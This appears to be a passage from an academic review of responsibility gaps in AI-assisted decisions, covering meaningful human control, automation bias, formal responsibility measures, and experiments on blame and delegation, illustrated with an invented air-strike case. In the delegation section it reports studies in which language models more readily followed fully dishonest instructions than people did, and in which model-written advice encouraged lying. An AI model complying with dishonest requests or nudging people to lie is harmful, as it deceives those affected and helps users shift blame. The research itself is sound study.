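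Both arguments set a high standard for knowledge. Matthias considers the reply that a manufacturer can know how often its lifts go wrong, but rejects it because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But people are often responsible for a risk without being able to predict the particular harm. A doctor who prescribes a drug that injures one patient in 100 can't know which patient it will be, but she has chosen to take the risk and has to be able to justify it. An army is in the same position if it buys a weapon that misidentifies one target in 100. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) likewise argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that a commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon that kills civilians can be culpable for the decision to use it, if he had enough knowledge and training.

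Johannes Himmelreich, Daniel Tigard and others have also denied that machines leave a responsibility gap that people cannot close. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds that a gap, if there is one, need not be a problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci summarise a similar position that Simpson and Müller defended in 2016. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI, provided that it lowers the total risk, minimises the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

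Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers and courts know what reasonable care means for a bridge but are still working it out for AI. They also worry that a "technically feasible" standard would let engineers judge their own work. Courts faced a similar problem with medical negligence and have been moving away from relying only on doctors' opinions of what a reasonable doctor would do. These are good reasons not to excuse AI developers yet, but they don't show that a death without a culprit is always a moral problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable.

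### When a person makes the decision

Most of Matthias's examples, like Sparrow's weapons, are machines that act on their own. But one is a system that looks for lung cancer cells in tissue samples, and Matthias asks whether a human expert could check its diagnoses and take responsibility for them. He dismisses the idea because the system was meant for places without an expert, and a hospital with one wouldn't need it. Hospitals now use experts and AI systems together, so that reason no longer holds. He also argues that a person can't properly supervise a machine that has better information or works too fast to follow, and these reasons still apply in some workplaces.

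Someone who receives advice can usually refuse it, which gives them control over the decision, so any gap in responsibility has to come from a lack of knowledge. In the invented warehouse case, the analyst had a photograph of a baker's vans and could have known that the system was wrong, so there is no gap. The commander saw only a signed report and could not have known that this building held flour. But if she knew that one report in 20 was wrong and ordered 100 strikes based on such reports, she should have expected about five to hit the wrong building. She may be able to justify that risk, but she can't say that the outcome was unforeseeable.

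She has a better excuse if the supplier exaggerated the system's accuracy and she had no way of finding out, but then the supplier is responsible. What Matthias calls a responsibility gap would remain only if nobody could have known the error rate, even with proper testing, and it was still reasonable to use the system. That could happen in conditions unlike any the developers had tested, though somebody has usually decided to go ahead without a test. With AI advice, the more common difficulty is that several people each have only part of the control and part of the knowledge.

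### Four gaps and meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has treated several problems as one. They distinguish four responsibility gaps, and point out that a bureaucracy or a company can produce gaps without machine learning. The table gives an example of each gap and the kind of remedy they favour.

| Gap | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability: nobody meets the conditions for blame | A self-driving car causes a crash that no single person could have predicted or prevented | Giving particular people the knowledge and ability to prevent harm |
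| Moral accountability: people can't explain their decisions to each other | A doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis | Making sure that users understand the system and their own part in the decision |
| Public accountability: officials can't explain decisions to the public | A government relies on a contractor that won't disclose how its system works | Keeping officials, and not only contractors, able to answer for the system |
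| Active responsibility: people don't see or don't act on their duty to prevent harm | Soldiers know the law but lack the training to resist pressure to misuse a weapon | Developing the skill, opportunity and motivation to act on the duty |

A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. A fund that compensates every victim without proof of fault solves the victims' financial problem, but it doesn't establish who was at fault or give anyone much reason to be more careful. Software that explains its outputs is also an incomplete remedy, because the explanation doesn't help a doctor who has to decide today if only specialists can understand it, and only months later. An explanation isn't always necessary for responsibility, since a commander who knows that a weapon is unpredictable can be responsible for using it without understanding why it selected a particular target.

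Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore recommend designing for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. They use Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's 2018 version, which has two conditions. The tracking condition requires the whole arrangement of people, software and rules to respond to the reasons that ought to matter. In the warehouse case, the arrangement failed this condition because the photograph of the baker's vans should have stopped the strike but did not. The tracing condition requires that, for every relevant action, at least one person understands what the system can and can't do, knows their own moral role, and is able to fulfil it.

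The warehouse case could fail the tracing condition too, even though three people approved the strike. A developer may know that the model gives too much weight to night deliveries, but never hear about the strike. The analyst has the photograph but doesn't know about the model's weakness, and the reviewer has four minutes per report. Together they have the necessary knowledge, but no one person has both enough of it and the ability to use it. Tracing is thus stricter than requiring human approval for every strike, which this chain would satisfy. Its weakness is that it requires "sufficient" knowledge and capacity, and an army and its critics could easily disagree about whether a two-day course is sufficient.

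### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

Political theorists call a version of this difficulty "the problem of many hands". When many officials contribute to a decision, outsiders struggle to find anyone to hold responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace the idea to work by Dennis Thompson in 1980 and Mark Bovens in 1998, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of public agencies that exchange data and each add a small error to a citizen's file. The citizen may not know whom to approach about the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* makes the related point that responsibility becomes harder to assign as systems become more complex.

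The phrase covers two different situations. In the first, somebody is seriously at fault but hard to identify. For example, an analyst deliberately leaves out the photograph, and after four people have signed off, nobody can tell who did it. Better records would solve that problem. In the second, several people make minor mistakes, any one of which might have been harmless alone. The analyst writes "probable" where "possible" would have been accurate, the reviewer skips one image, and the commander reads only the summary. Even perfect records would not identify anyone whose fault was as serious as the harm.

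Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, suggests that blame will fall on a person who had little control. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column published in The Straits Times, explains that this person is often whoever made the final decision, because they are the obvious one to blame even if the system worked too fast for them to check or encouraged them to trust it.

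The problem of many hands suggests that an inquiry into the strike on the flour warehouse would name nobody, while the moral crumple zone suggests that it would name the commander or the reviewer. In both cases, the officer who set the four-minute limit would escape blame. The obvious remedies for these two outcomes conflict. Making one person answerable for every strike prevents the first but makes the second more likely, unless that person also gets the time and authority to stop a strike. Sharing responsibility among everyone who signed protects the commander but makes it easier for each of them to blame someone else.

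Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite John Danaher's suggestion that people who find no legitimate target for their anger may look for a scapegoat. This makes the idea that nobody gets blamed compatible with the idea that the wrong person does, but it also makes them hard to test, because an inquiry with either result would seem to confirm the theory. The theory would have to predict which will happen. One guess is that an individual is blamed when the harm is sudden and one name is attached to the final act, as with an air strike, and that nobody is blamed when thousands of small decisions cause the harm gradually, as with wrongly refused benefits. Researchers can test such guesses with experiments on blame and with records of real inquiries.

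### What is wrong with deferring to a machine

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, ask what, if anything, a person does wrong by following a machine. They distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, someone follows the system without looking at available evidence against it, as the reviewer did who never opened the imagery. In the strong form, someone has looked at that evidence and follows the system anyway, as the analyst did who wrote "probable" despite the photograph. The evidence has to be within reasonable reach, so they would not call a reviewer biased if the workload made checking impossible.

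They consider weak automation bias a kind of negligence, like driving without looking at the road. The strong form is harder to describe, because the person did look. Their example is an experienced radiologist whose AI system classifies a lump in a patient's lung as benign. She sees that the lump has irregular, spiky edges and that the patient has smoked heavily, both well-known warning signs. She thinks the lump is probably not benign, but she discharges the patient because she believes the system is more reliable than she is.

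Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a doctor who follows the system against her own belief has given up some of her autonomy. They admit that this doesn't apply to a doctor who is unsure and reasonably trusts the system more than herself. But if such a doctor keeps deferring as the system's errors accumulate, without trusting it any less, they question whether she can still revise her beliefs. They also blame workplaces. If staff have to justify every departure from the system's recommendation but never have to justify following one, they may stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide.

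The radiologist may not be inconsistent. If she believes the system is more reliable than she is, her final opinion is that the lump is probably benign, and discharging the patient fits that opinion. Deferring to the system need not take away her autonomy, just as people keep theirs when they follow a lawyer's advice against their own first impression.

Jovchevski and colleagues have a stronger argument about what the radiologist owes the patient. People who make grave decisions about others have a duty to justify them with reasons that concern the case. A radiologist who says "There was evidence against the system's answer, but it has usually been right" has given a reason to trust the system, but none that concerns this patient's lung. They argue that such a reason isn't enough when a life is at stake, because the person is kept involved to treat the system's output as open to challenge.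 They even consider a fatal error that results from such deference morally more troubling than the same error by a fully autonomous system.

Whether they are right depends on why the hospital wants a radiologist to make the decision. If the aim is accuracy, and radiologists who overrule the system are wrong more often than right, then patients should prefer a radiologist who defers. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system is reliably and significantly better than people at a task that people can't check. If the aim is to have someone who can answer to the patient, deference defeats that aim even when the diagnosis is correct. Their comparison with an autonomous system is the hardest part of their argument to accept, because a radiologist who usually defers will still catch some errors that an autonomous system would not.

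They also have to show that strong automation bias occurs. They cite as examples the pathologists in Rosbach's experiment who gave up correct estimates for wrong ones, and say that those pathologists' confidence doesn't matter. Collins's objection applies to any of the pathologists who were unsure and had good reason to trust the system. Their invented example of a loan officer is more convincing because he has a specific reason to trust the system less in this case. He knows that it was trained on data containing few people with irregular incomes and that the applicant has an irregular income, but he accepts its "high-risk" label because the system is usually right.

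Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which people decided whether to cooperate with another player. Among those who thought the other player was very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent of the control group cooperated, compared with 44 per cent of those who received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. The AI label had a much larger effect here than in the experiments with teachers, cadets and doctors, so an effect this large may be particular to this game.

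People can also defer to a system without trusting it. Doctors who prescribe against the recommendations of NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, may be flagged as overprescribers and could lose their licence. Jovchevski and colleagues find this deference troubling too, but they attribute it to the institution's incentives. A doctor who gives in to such pressure may still judge the system's quality accurately.

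### Votes and vetoes

The arguments so far give no way of comparing how responsible several people are. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a number for this, which concerns responsibility in the causal sense. A person's score depends on how close they came to being able to change the outcome:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this person. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before one voter's choice decided the result. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, *k* is 0 and each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. Anyone who did not contribute to the outcome, such as the five who voted for the other candidate, has a degree of 0.

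A decision chain in which every approver holds a veto is like the 6–5 vote. The analyst, the reviewer and the commander each score 1 for the strike, because any one of them could have prevented it by refusing. Adding a fourth approver with a veto would not reduce anybody's score, because the scores don't have to add up to 1. Three approvers who each feel one-third responsible are therefore mistaken, at least about causes. Five bystanders who all fail to fetch help also score 1 each, since any one of them could have fetched it. But if all three approvers refuse a strike, each scores only 1/3 for stopping it, because one refusal would have made a difference only if the other two had approved.

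The score can depend on how someone models the case. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first. A simple model gives Suzy a score of 1/2, because her throw makes a difference only if Billy doesn't throw. A more detailed model, which records whose rock hit the bottle, can give her a 1. Anyone scoring a reviewer who says "if I hadn't signed, a colleague would have" faces the same choice of model.

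Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they believed before acting. Suppose that ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

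Under this definition, if the reviewer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the warehouse is harmless, and expects the commander to approve anything he signs, his degree of blame for destroying a harmless building is 0.05. If he expects the commander to catch four mistakes out of five, it falls to 0.01. The others can reason in the same way, so all three may have very little blame for a strike that any of them could have stopped. Chockler and Halpern point out that a court may instead want to base blame on what a person should have believed. If the reviewer ought to have opened the photograph, and it would have raised his estimate from 5 per cent to 90, his degree of blame is 0.9 when he expects the commander to approve anything he signs.

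Some evidence suggests that Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility matches how people think. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people judged the members of groups that had played a triangle-counting game. The measure predicted these judgements better than two alternatives, one of which was based only on how far each player's count was from the truth. However, predicting people's judgements in a simple game doesn't prove that those judgements are right.

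Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and what else they could have done, though they say a moral judgement needs both. An analyst who hid the photograph and a commander who never knew about it both score 1. The baker also scores 1 if the system would have answered "flour" had he delivered by day. The measure works well for finding everyone who could have prevented a strike, but an inquiry would still have to work out which of them were at fault.

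### How much a person adds to the machine

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, object that a 1/(*k* + 1) measure looks back at a single known outcome. Someone designing a system needs to know in advance how much its user will contribute on average. Their own measure is the share of uncertainty about the action that remains once the machine's output is known:

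responsibility = H(*Z* | *Y*) / H(*Z*)

*Z* is the action taken and *Y* is the machine's output. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a choice between two actions, one of which has probability *p*, it is:

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The entropy H equals 1 when the two actions are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. H(*Z*) is an outsider's uncertainty about the action before seeing the machine's output, and H(*Z* | *Y*) is the average uncertainty afterwards. The person's score is 0 if the output always reveals the action and 1 if it reveals nothing about it.

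Suppose that a machine recommends "strike" half the time and "hold" half the time, and that a commander departs from its recommendation at random in 10 per cent of cases. Before seeing the recommendation, an outsider has no idea which action she will take, so H(*Z*) is 1. Afterwards the outsider can be 90 per cent sure, and the remaining uncertainty is:

−0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 = 0.47

Her score is therefore 0.47. If she departs from the recommendation in only 1 per cent of cases, it is 0.08. The score differs from the share of decisions she changes because even occasional exceptions make her behaviour much harder to predict.

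Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simulated weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to a person. They assumed that the person is perfectly rational, knows how accurate the machine is, and has information separate from the machine's. When the machine was more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from non-targets, the person's score fell below 0.2. When it was more than three times as good, the score was close to 0. When the two were equally good, the person scored about 0.4 to 0.6 if both were accurate, and 0.6 to 0.8 if both were poor. The score also rose when the person and the machine's designers disagreed about how bad each kind of mistake was, because the person then had reason to rely on the machine less.

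In this model, it made no difference whether the person had to approve each attack or could only cancel it, although the calculation ignores time pressure. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, because a person can have the final say on every attack and still have almost no influence on which attacks take place. They warn that such a person may face unjustified legal liability and blame themselves for outcomes they contributed very little to. Elish calls this situation a moral crumple zone, and the model measures how small the person's contribution is.

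But a low score doesn't always mean that the person is unimportant. Suppose an analyst never looks at the machine's output, and the analyst and the machine are each right 95 per cent of the time, with unrelated errors. They will agree in 90.5 per cent of cases because both are usually right. The analyst makes every decision alone but scores only 0.45, slightly less than the commander who copies the machine and departs from it at random one time in ten. If both were right 99 per cent of the time, the analyst's score would fall to 0.14. Independent agreement lowers the score because the formula counts it the same way as copying.

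Random dissent raises the score for a similar reason. If the machine is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, a commander who reverses exactly those decisions scores 0.08, and so does one who reverses a random 1 per cent, although the first prevents every mistake and nearly all of the second's reversals are mistakes. A commander who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends scores 0. The radiologists who gave an AI system's predictions too little weight would probably score higher than an ideal user, even though underweighting the predictions made them less accurate.

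The two formal measures can give very different results for the same person. A commander who has a veto but departs from the machine's advice in only 1 per cent of cases scores 1 for any particular strike on Chockler and Halpern's measure, and 0.08 on Douer and Meyer's. The scores differ because she could have stopped that strike but rarely stops any. The first score is relevant to an inquiry into one strike, and the second to an army deciding whether her approval is a real safeguard. Neither score shows whether she meets the tracing condition. A well-trained commander who has plenty of time, checks every file and finds nothing to correct could fully meet that condition and still score 0 on Douer and Meyer's measure.

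Douer and Meyer's score may be most useful for comparing a person's behavior with that of an ideal user in the same position. If an ideal commander would score 0.45 and the real one scores 0.08, she is probably following the machine when her own information should have changed the decision. To find out why, an investigator would have to ask how long she had for each file and what happened to the last officer who disagreed.

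## Experiments on felt responsibility, moral cover and blame

A commander who approves almost everything a machine recommends may no longer feel that the decisions are hers. She may also feel that they are hers but be glad of an excuse, or think that overruling the machine and being wrong would end her career. Because her approvals look the same in each case, they can't be used on their own to identify the reason. Experimenters have instead asked people how responsible they feel, given them chances to profit at someone else's expense, and asked observers whom they would punish.

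### Asking people how responsible they feel

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, asked people how responsible they felt just after they had divided some money. The 399 participants, mostly students at a German university, played a dictator game, in which one person decides and the recipient has to accept the result. The decider could take €12 and leave the recipient €2, or give each of them €10. A selfish choice gained the decider €2 and cost the recipient €8.

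Some participants decided alone how to divide the money. Others decided with a second person, and the selfish division took effect only if both chose it. In a third version, a computer made the second person's choice, but that person still received the money. Participants knew that the computer chose the selfish option as often as people had in earlier sessions.

Before learning the outcome, the deciders rated their responsibility for it from 0 to 100. Those with a human partner gave ratings 14 points lower, on average, than those who decided alone. Ratings with a computer partner were another 2 points lower, a difference small enough to be chance. A computer partner apparently reduced people's sense of responsibility as much as a human one did. Kirchkamp and Strobel had expected people to feel more responsible with a computer, because a computer can't bear responsibility and so shouldn't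 be able to take any of it away.

The abstract of the conference version by Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017) reports a strong effect on perceived responsibility, while the abstract of the journal version (2019) reports none. The detailed results suggest that both could describe the same experiment, because having a partner affected perceived responsibility but replacing a human partner with a computer did not. The exception was responsibility for the partner's own payment, which deciders rated 19 points higher when a computer replaced the partner. This makes sense because the partner could no longer look after their own interests.

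It is less clear whether these people were wrong to feel less responsible. Each decider had a veto, so on Chockler and Halpern's measure each would score 1 for a selfish division that went through. But they gave their ratings before they knew what their partner had chosen. Unlike someone deciding alone, they knew their choice might not settle the matter, so at least part of the 14-point difference could be accurate.

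The lower ratings also did not come with clearly worse behaviour. Selfish choices were most common with a human partner, less common with a computer and least common when people decided alone, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The same was true of guilt. With about 60 deciders in each version, the experiment could have missed a moderate change in behaviour. Kirchkamp and Strobel cite a smaller study by Dana and colleagues in which 65 per cent of people chose selfishly with a human partner, compared with 26 per cent of those deciding alone.

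*Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prevel and colleagues, 2023) used a task closer to the commander's. Thirty-one cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators with a radar display that showed friendly troops and, in most trials, one enemy position. If they left an enemy alone, five friendly troops died. Attacking removed the enemy, but in the hard trials it could also kill 10, 20 or 30 friendly troops, with a probability of 10 to 50 per cent depending on how close they were. With 20 troops at a risk of 40 per cent, for example, an attack would kill eight on average, so holding fire was better.

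The cadets worked with a basic display, with the same display plus a scale showing the risk of an attack, and with a system that recommended whether to attack. After each block of trials they rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely). The average rating was 84 with the basic display, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendations. The cadets could ignore the recommendations, so they had the same power to decide throughout.

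*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), by the same group, compared an aggressive AI system, a conservative one and no AI. The systems influenced what the cadets did in the hard trials. The cadets said they felt less responsible with either system than without one, even though an aggressive system and a conservative one can't both be right about the same hard case. This makes the result more worrying than the pilot's, where following the system was sensible because it always recommended the option with the lower expected losses.

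### Measuring agency by timing a tone

People's reports of their own responsibility may be wrong or insincere. The students in Darley and Latané's larger groups denied that the presence of others had affected them, although it had. Cadets who rate their responsibility after each kind of assistance can also guess what the experimenters expect and answer accordingly.

Salatino's group therefore added an indirect measure called intentional binding. When a cadet confirmed his choice, a tone followed 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, and he estimated the delay. In 2002, Haggard and colleagues reported that people perceive a shorter gap between a movement and its effect when they move deliberately than when the movement is involuntary. Many psychologists now treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency, the feeling of causing something through one's own action. The method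 doesn't require participants to think about blame, so they have little temptation to give a flattering answer.

The cadets' stated responsibility fell as the machine helped more, but Salatino and colleagues found no effect of its help on the cadets' estimates of the delay. The researchers had expected one because Berberian and colleagues had found weaker binding with more automation in a 2012 flight-simulator study. They also expected stronger binding in the hard trials, in which friendly lives were at stake, but the cadets judged an average delay of 500 milliseconds to be about 381 in the hard trials and about 353 in the easy ones. The longer estimate in the hard trials indicates weaker binding. In the 2025 experiment, the implicit sense of agency was instead stronger in the hard trials.

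One reason for such inconsistency may be that intentional binding doesn't specifically measure intention. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, Suzuki and colleagues used virtual reality to compare pressing a button with only watching a virtual hand press it. The delay between the press and its effect seemed equally short in both cases, although participants reported more agency when they pressed the button themselves. The researchers suggested that any two events that seem to be cause and effect appear closer together in time, even if nobody acted intentionally.

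Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024) could not reproduce Suzuki's result in *Intentional binding*. They suspected that because Suzuki's participants faced short and long delays in random order, their estimates had drifted towards the middle, which would hide real differences. When Wiesing and Zimmermann presented each delay in a separate block, people who pressed the button estimated the delay at 271 milliseconds on average, and people who watched the virtual hand estimated it at 335. But later experiments with random order, including a direct replication, also failed to reproduce Suzuki's result, so the order of the delays can't be the whole explanation.

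Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*, compared voluntary movements with passive ones, in which the participant's body was moved for them. Both made the delay before the outcome seem shorter than an outside event did, and voluntary movements did not shorten it any further. Kong and colleagues attribute the shortening to how the brain combines and predicts sensations, and advise researchers to reconsider using it as a measure of agency.

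Until psychologists settle this, the timing results are weak evidence about responsibility in either direction. Even a sound measure of agency would show only whether a cadet felt he had caused a tone. A reviewer can vividly feel that she pressed the "approve" key and still think the decision was the system's.

### Feeling less responsible because one contributes less

Someone who contributes less to a decision may be right to feel less responsible for it, at least in the causal sense. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared how responsible people felt with how much they actually contributed. Sixty students played factory inspectors rejecting defective items. Each item appeared on the screen as a rectangle, and defective ones were usually longer than intact ones. A red or green light showed how an automatic system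 had classified each item.

For half of the students, the lengths overlapped so much that even an ideal inspector working alone would have been right only 69 per cent of the time. For the other half, that figure was about 87 per cent. Every student worked with a system that was right 69 per cent of the time and with one that was right 87 per cent of the time. The researchers compared the students with an ideal user in each situation using their responsibility score, which is lower the more predictably a person follows the machine.

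| Ideal inspector's accuracy alone | System's accuracy | Ideal user's score | Students' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 69% | 87% | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| 87% | 69% | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 87% | 87% | 0.47 | 0.60 |

The students who faced the hard task with the better system contributed almost four times as much as an ideal user would have. This made them less accurate, and they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the light. Like the radiologists who gave too little weight to an AI system's predictions, they relied too much on their own judgement, which was worse than the machine's.

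The students were better at judging their own contribution than at making the decisions. Across two experiments, their ratings of their contribution correlated strongly with the scores calculated from their behaviour and with the ideal user's scores. The Belgian cadets' lower ratings may also be partly accurate, because a cadet who receives a recommendation no longer has to work out the expected losses himself.

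But Douer and Meyer asked mainly about contribution, such as whether students had relied more on the system than on their own eyes and whether they could have done as well without it. Someone could answer honestly that he had contributed little and still be answerable for the result, because checking it was his job. The danger is that people who feel they added little to a decision will conclude that they no longer have to check it.

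In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues examined whether shifting responsibility to an AI is linked to making mistakes. Two hundred people classified prices online with AI advice, and some also saw which features had led to each recommendation. Explanations that made the system seem more transparent were associated with fewer switches from a correct answer to a wrong one. But perceived transparency was also associated with more trust in the system's competence and with placing more responsibility on it, and both were associated with more of these switches.

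This fits the idea that people check less when they regard the system as responsible. However, the researchers randomly assigned the explanations, not the feeling of responsibility. People who follow a system because they are tired or unsure may also regard it as responsible, so the feeling may not be what causes the mistakes. The cockpit studies that linked accountability with careful checking have the same weakness.

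### Advice as an excuse

People may also seek advice to feel or appear less responsible. Harvey and Fischer (1997) listed sharing responsibility as one of three reasons for taking advice, alongside improving one's judgement and not wanting to reject an offer of help. An adviser can serve this purpose by being credible enough to mention afterwards, even if the advice is inaccurate.

Margarita Leib and colleagues tested whether advice can make people less honest. Participants rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting a higher number. The researchers couldn't tell whether any one person lied, but honest reports from a large group should average about 3.5, so a much higher average shows that some people lied. Before reporting, some participants read advice that encouraged honesty or dishonesty. A language model wrote some of the advice and people wrote the rest, and only some participants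 knew which they were reading.

Advice that encouraged dishonesty made people lie more, and the language model's advice was about as effective as people's. Advice that encouraged honesty had no clear effect. Knowing whether the advice came from a person or the model made no difference. Like the experiments with teachers, cadets and school boards, this one gives little reason to think that advice influences people more when it comes from a machine.

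It also leaves open whether the advice worked by providing moral cover. A person who reads "everyone rounds up a little" may lie because she can blame the adviser, or because she now believes that lying is normal and that she would be foolish not to do it. If people mainly wanted someone to blame, it might matter whether the adviser was a person or a program, but perhaps both serve equally well, as both kinds of partner did in the German dictator game.

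### Giving the machine the dirty work

Experiments on delegation have produced much larger effects than experiments on advice, but they are not evidence about advice. A person who takes advice to lie still has to enter the false number herself, and delegating the reporting removes that step.

Köbis and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in *Nature* in 2025. They again used die rolls that paid more for higher reported numbers, but let some participants hand the reporting to a machine. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. When they gave the machine explicit rules, such as which number to report after a roll of three, honesty fell to about 75 per cent. It fell further when they trained the machine by choosing examples. It was lowest, at 12 to 16 per cent, when they only set a goal by choosing how far the machine should favour profit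 over accuracy.

The likely explanation is that a vague instruction spares people from spelling out the lie. Someone who moves a setting towards profit can leave the method to the machine and avoid thinking about it, while someone who writes "if the die shows one, report six" knows what she is asking for. Some participants may not have realised that favouring profit meant false reports, so the goal-setting result may overstate dishonesty. But honesty also fell, by about 20 percentage points, when people wrote explicit rules and could not have misunderstood this.

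A dishonest instruction does harm only if a person or machine carries it out. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, machines were often more likely than people to follow fully dishonest instructions. A human assistant asked to falsify a report may refuse, even if refusing costs money, because they would have to live with having done it. A language model has no such reason to refuse unless its developers have trained or instructed it to.

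Much AI "advice" in offices involves some delegation. If an analyst asks a language model what a warehouse contains, she is asking for advice. If she asks it to write the strongest possible case that the warehouse holds rockets, she has delegated the selection of evidence. She can then sign a one-sided report without having left out contrary evidence, such as the baker's vans, herself. Intelligence analysts and benefits officers do use software that accepts goals in place of rules, but the participants in the *Nature* study were misreporting dice rolls for small sums, so it is a guess that these professionals would behave in the same way.

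Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, studied who chooses to involve an AI. Participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient, and could bring an AI into the transaction. Those who did so gave less, and the researchers connect this with the responsibility that people placed on the AI. But the AI may not have made anyone less generous, because people who already intended to keep the money may have been more likely to choose it.

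The evidence is mixed on whether people prefer a machine or a human delegate for this purpose. In a 2016 experiment by Gogoll and Uhl, which Kirchkamp and Strobel describe, participants could hand a decision that affected a third party to another person or to an algorithm that copied people's earlier behaviour. Only about 27 per cent chose the algorithm. More recent work has found greater demand for an AI delegate than a human one in a moral decision. Both AI and attitudes to it changed a good deal between the two studies.

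### Whom observers punish

An excuse protects a person from other people's blame only if those people accept it. When several people and a machine have contributed to a harm, observers must pick out what caused it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, call this "cause selection" and consider it a critical first step in establishing liability.

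*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) found that observers regard even basic AI assistants as sharing responsibility with their users, although they also strongly perceive the assistants as tools. More active assistants received more credit for good outcomes than blame for bad ones. This puts users at a disadvantage, because they share more of the credit than of the blame. The pattern resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that these users had not necessarily lost control.

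*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which people who delegated a harmful decision could avoid punishment more easily if they had delegated it to a machine rather than to another person. If that holds outside the laboratory, officials have a reason to automate the decisions they expect to cause trouble. In the 2016 experiment, however, impartial observers rewarded people more for delegating to a person than to a computer, whatever the outcome. The results differ even though Gogoll and Uhl worked on both experiments. Whether delegating to a machine protects people from blame probably depends on the task and on whether observers are judging the harm or the choice to delegate.

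How harshly people punish someone who received advice seems to depend more on what the advice was than on whether it came from an AI or a person. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra let evaluators punish real decision-makers who had received advice from an AI, from a person or not at all. Evaluators punished selfish people less when they had followed selfish advice than when they had received no advice, and more when they had acted against advice to be generous. They considered selfish people more responsible when they had followed an AI than when they had followed a person, but did not punish them more.

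When the outcome is bad, a recommendation therefore gives some protection to a person who followed it and makes matters worse for one who ignored it. Ignoring advice to be generous is a sign of bad character, which explains some of the harsher punishment. A doctor who rejects a recommendation because she honestly disagrees hasn't shown bad character, so it takes separate evidence to know whether jurors would treat her the same way.

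### What mock jurors expect of doctors

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who chose a drug dose with AI advice. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient then came to harm. Participants judged whether the doctor had acted reasonably, which is close to the question a jury answers in a malpractice case.

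When the AI recommended standard care, a doctor who accepted the advice was better protected than one who rejected it, unsurprisingly, since rejecting it meant departing from both the AI's advice and ordinary practice. When the advice was unusual, a doctor who rejected it and gave the standard dose had no similar advantage over one who accepted it. Participants apparently cared about both customary practice and agreement with the AI, and in these cases a doctor could satisfy only one of them. Rejecting the AI's advice could therefore increase a doctor's legal risk, and it did not clearly reduce that risk in either case.

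Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had detected the abnormality than if the radiologist had worked without AI. If the system had missed it too, they were not clearly less likely to side with the patient than if the radiologist had worked without AI. The AI's detection had less effect when the jurors also learned how often the system raised false alarms.

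That last result suggests that hindsight is part of the problem. Jurors know that the patient had a bleed, so the AI's flag looks to them like a warning any careful doctor would have heeded. But when the radiologist saw the flag, it might have been her twentieth that week, and harmless shadows might have caused the other 19. Jurors who know the false-alarm rate can partly understand how the flag looked to her.

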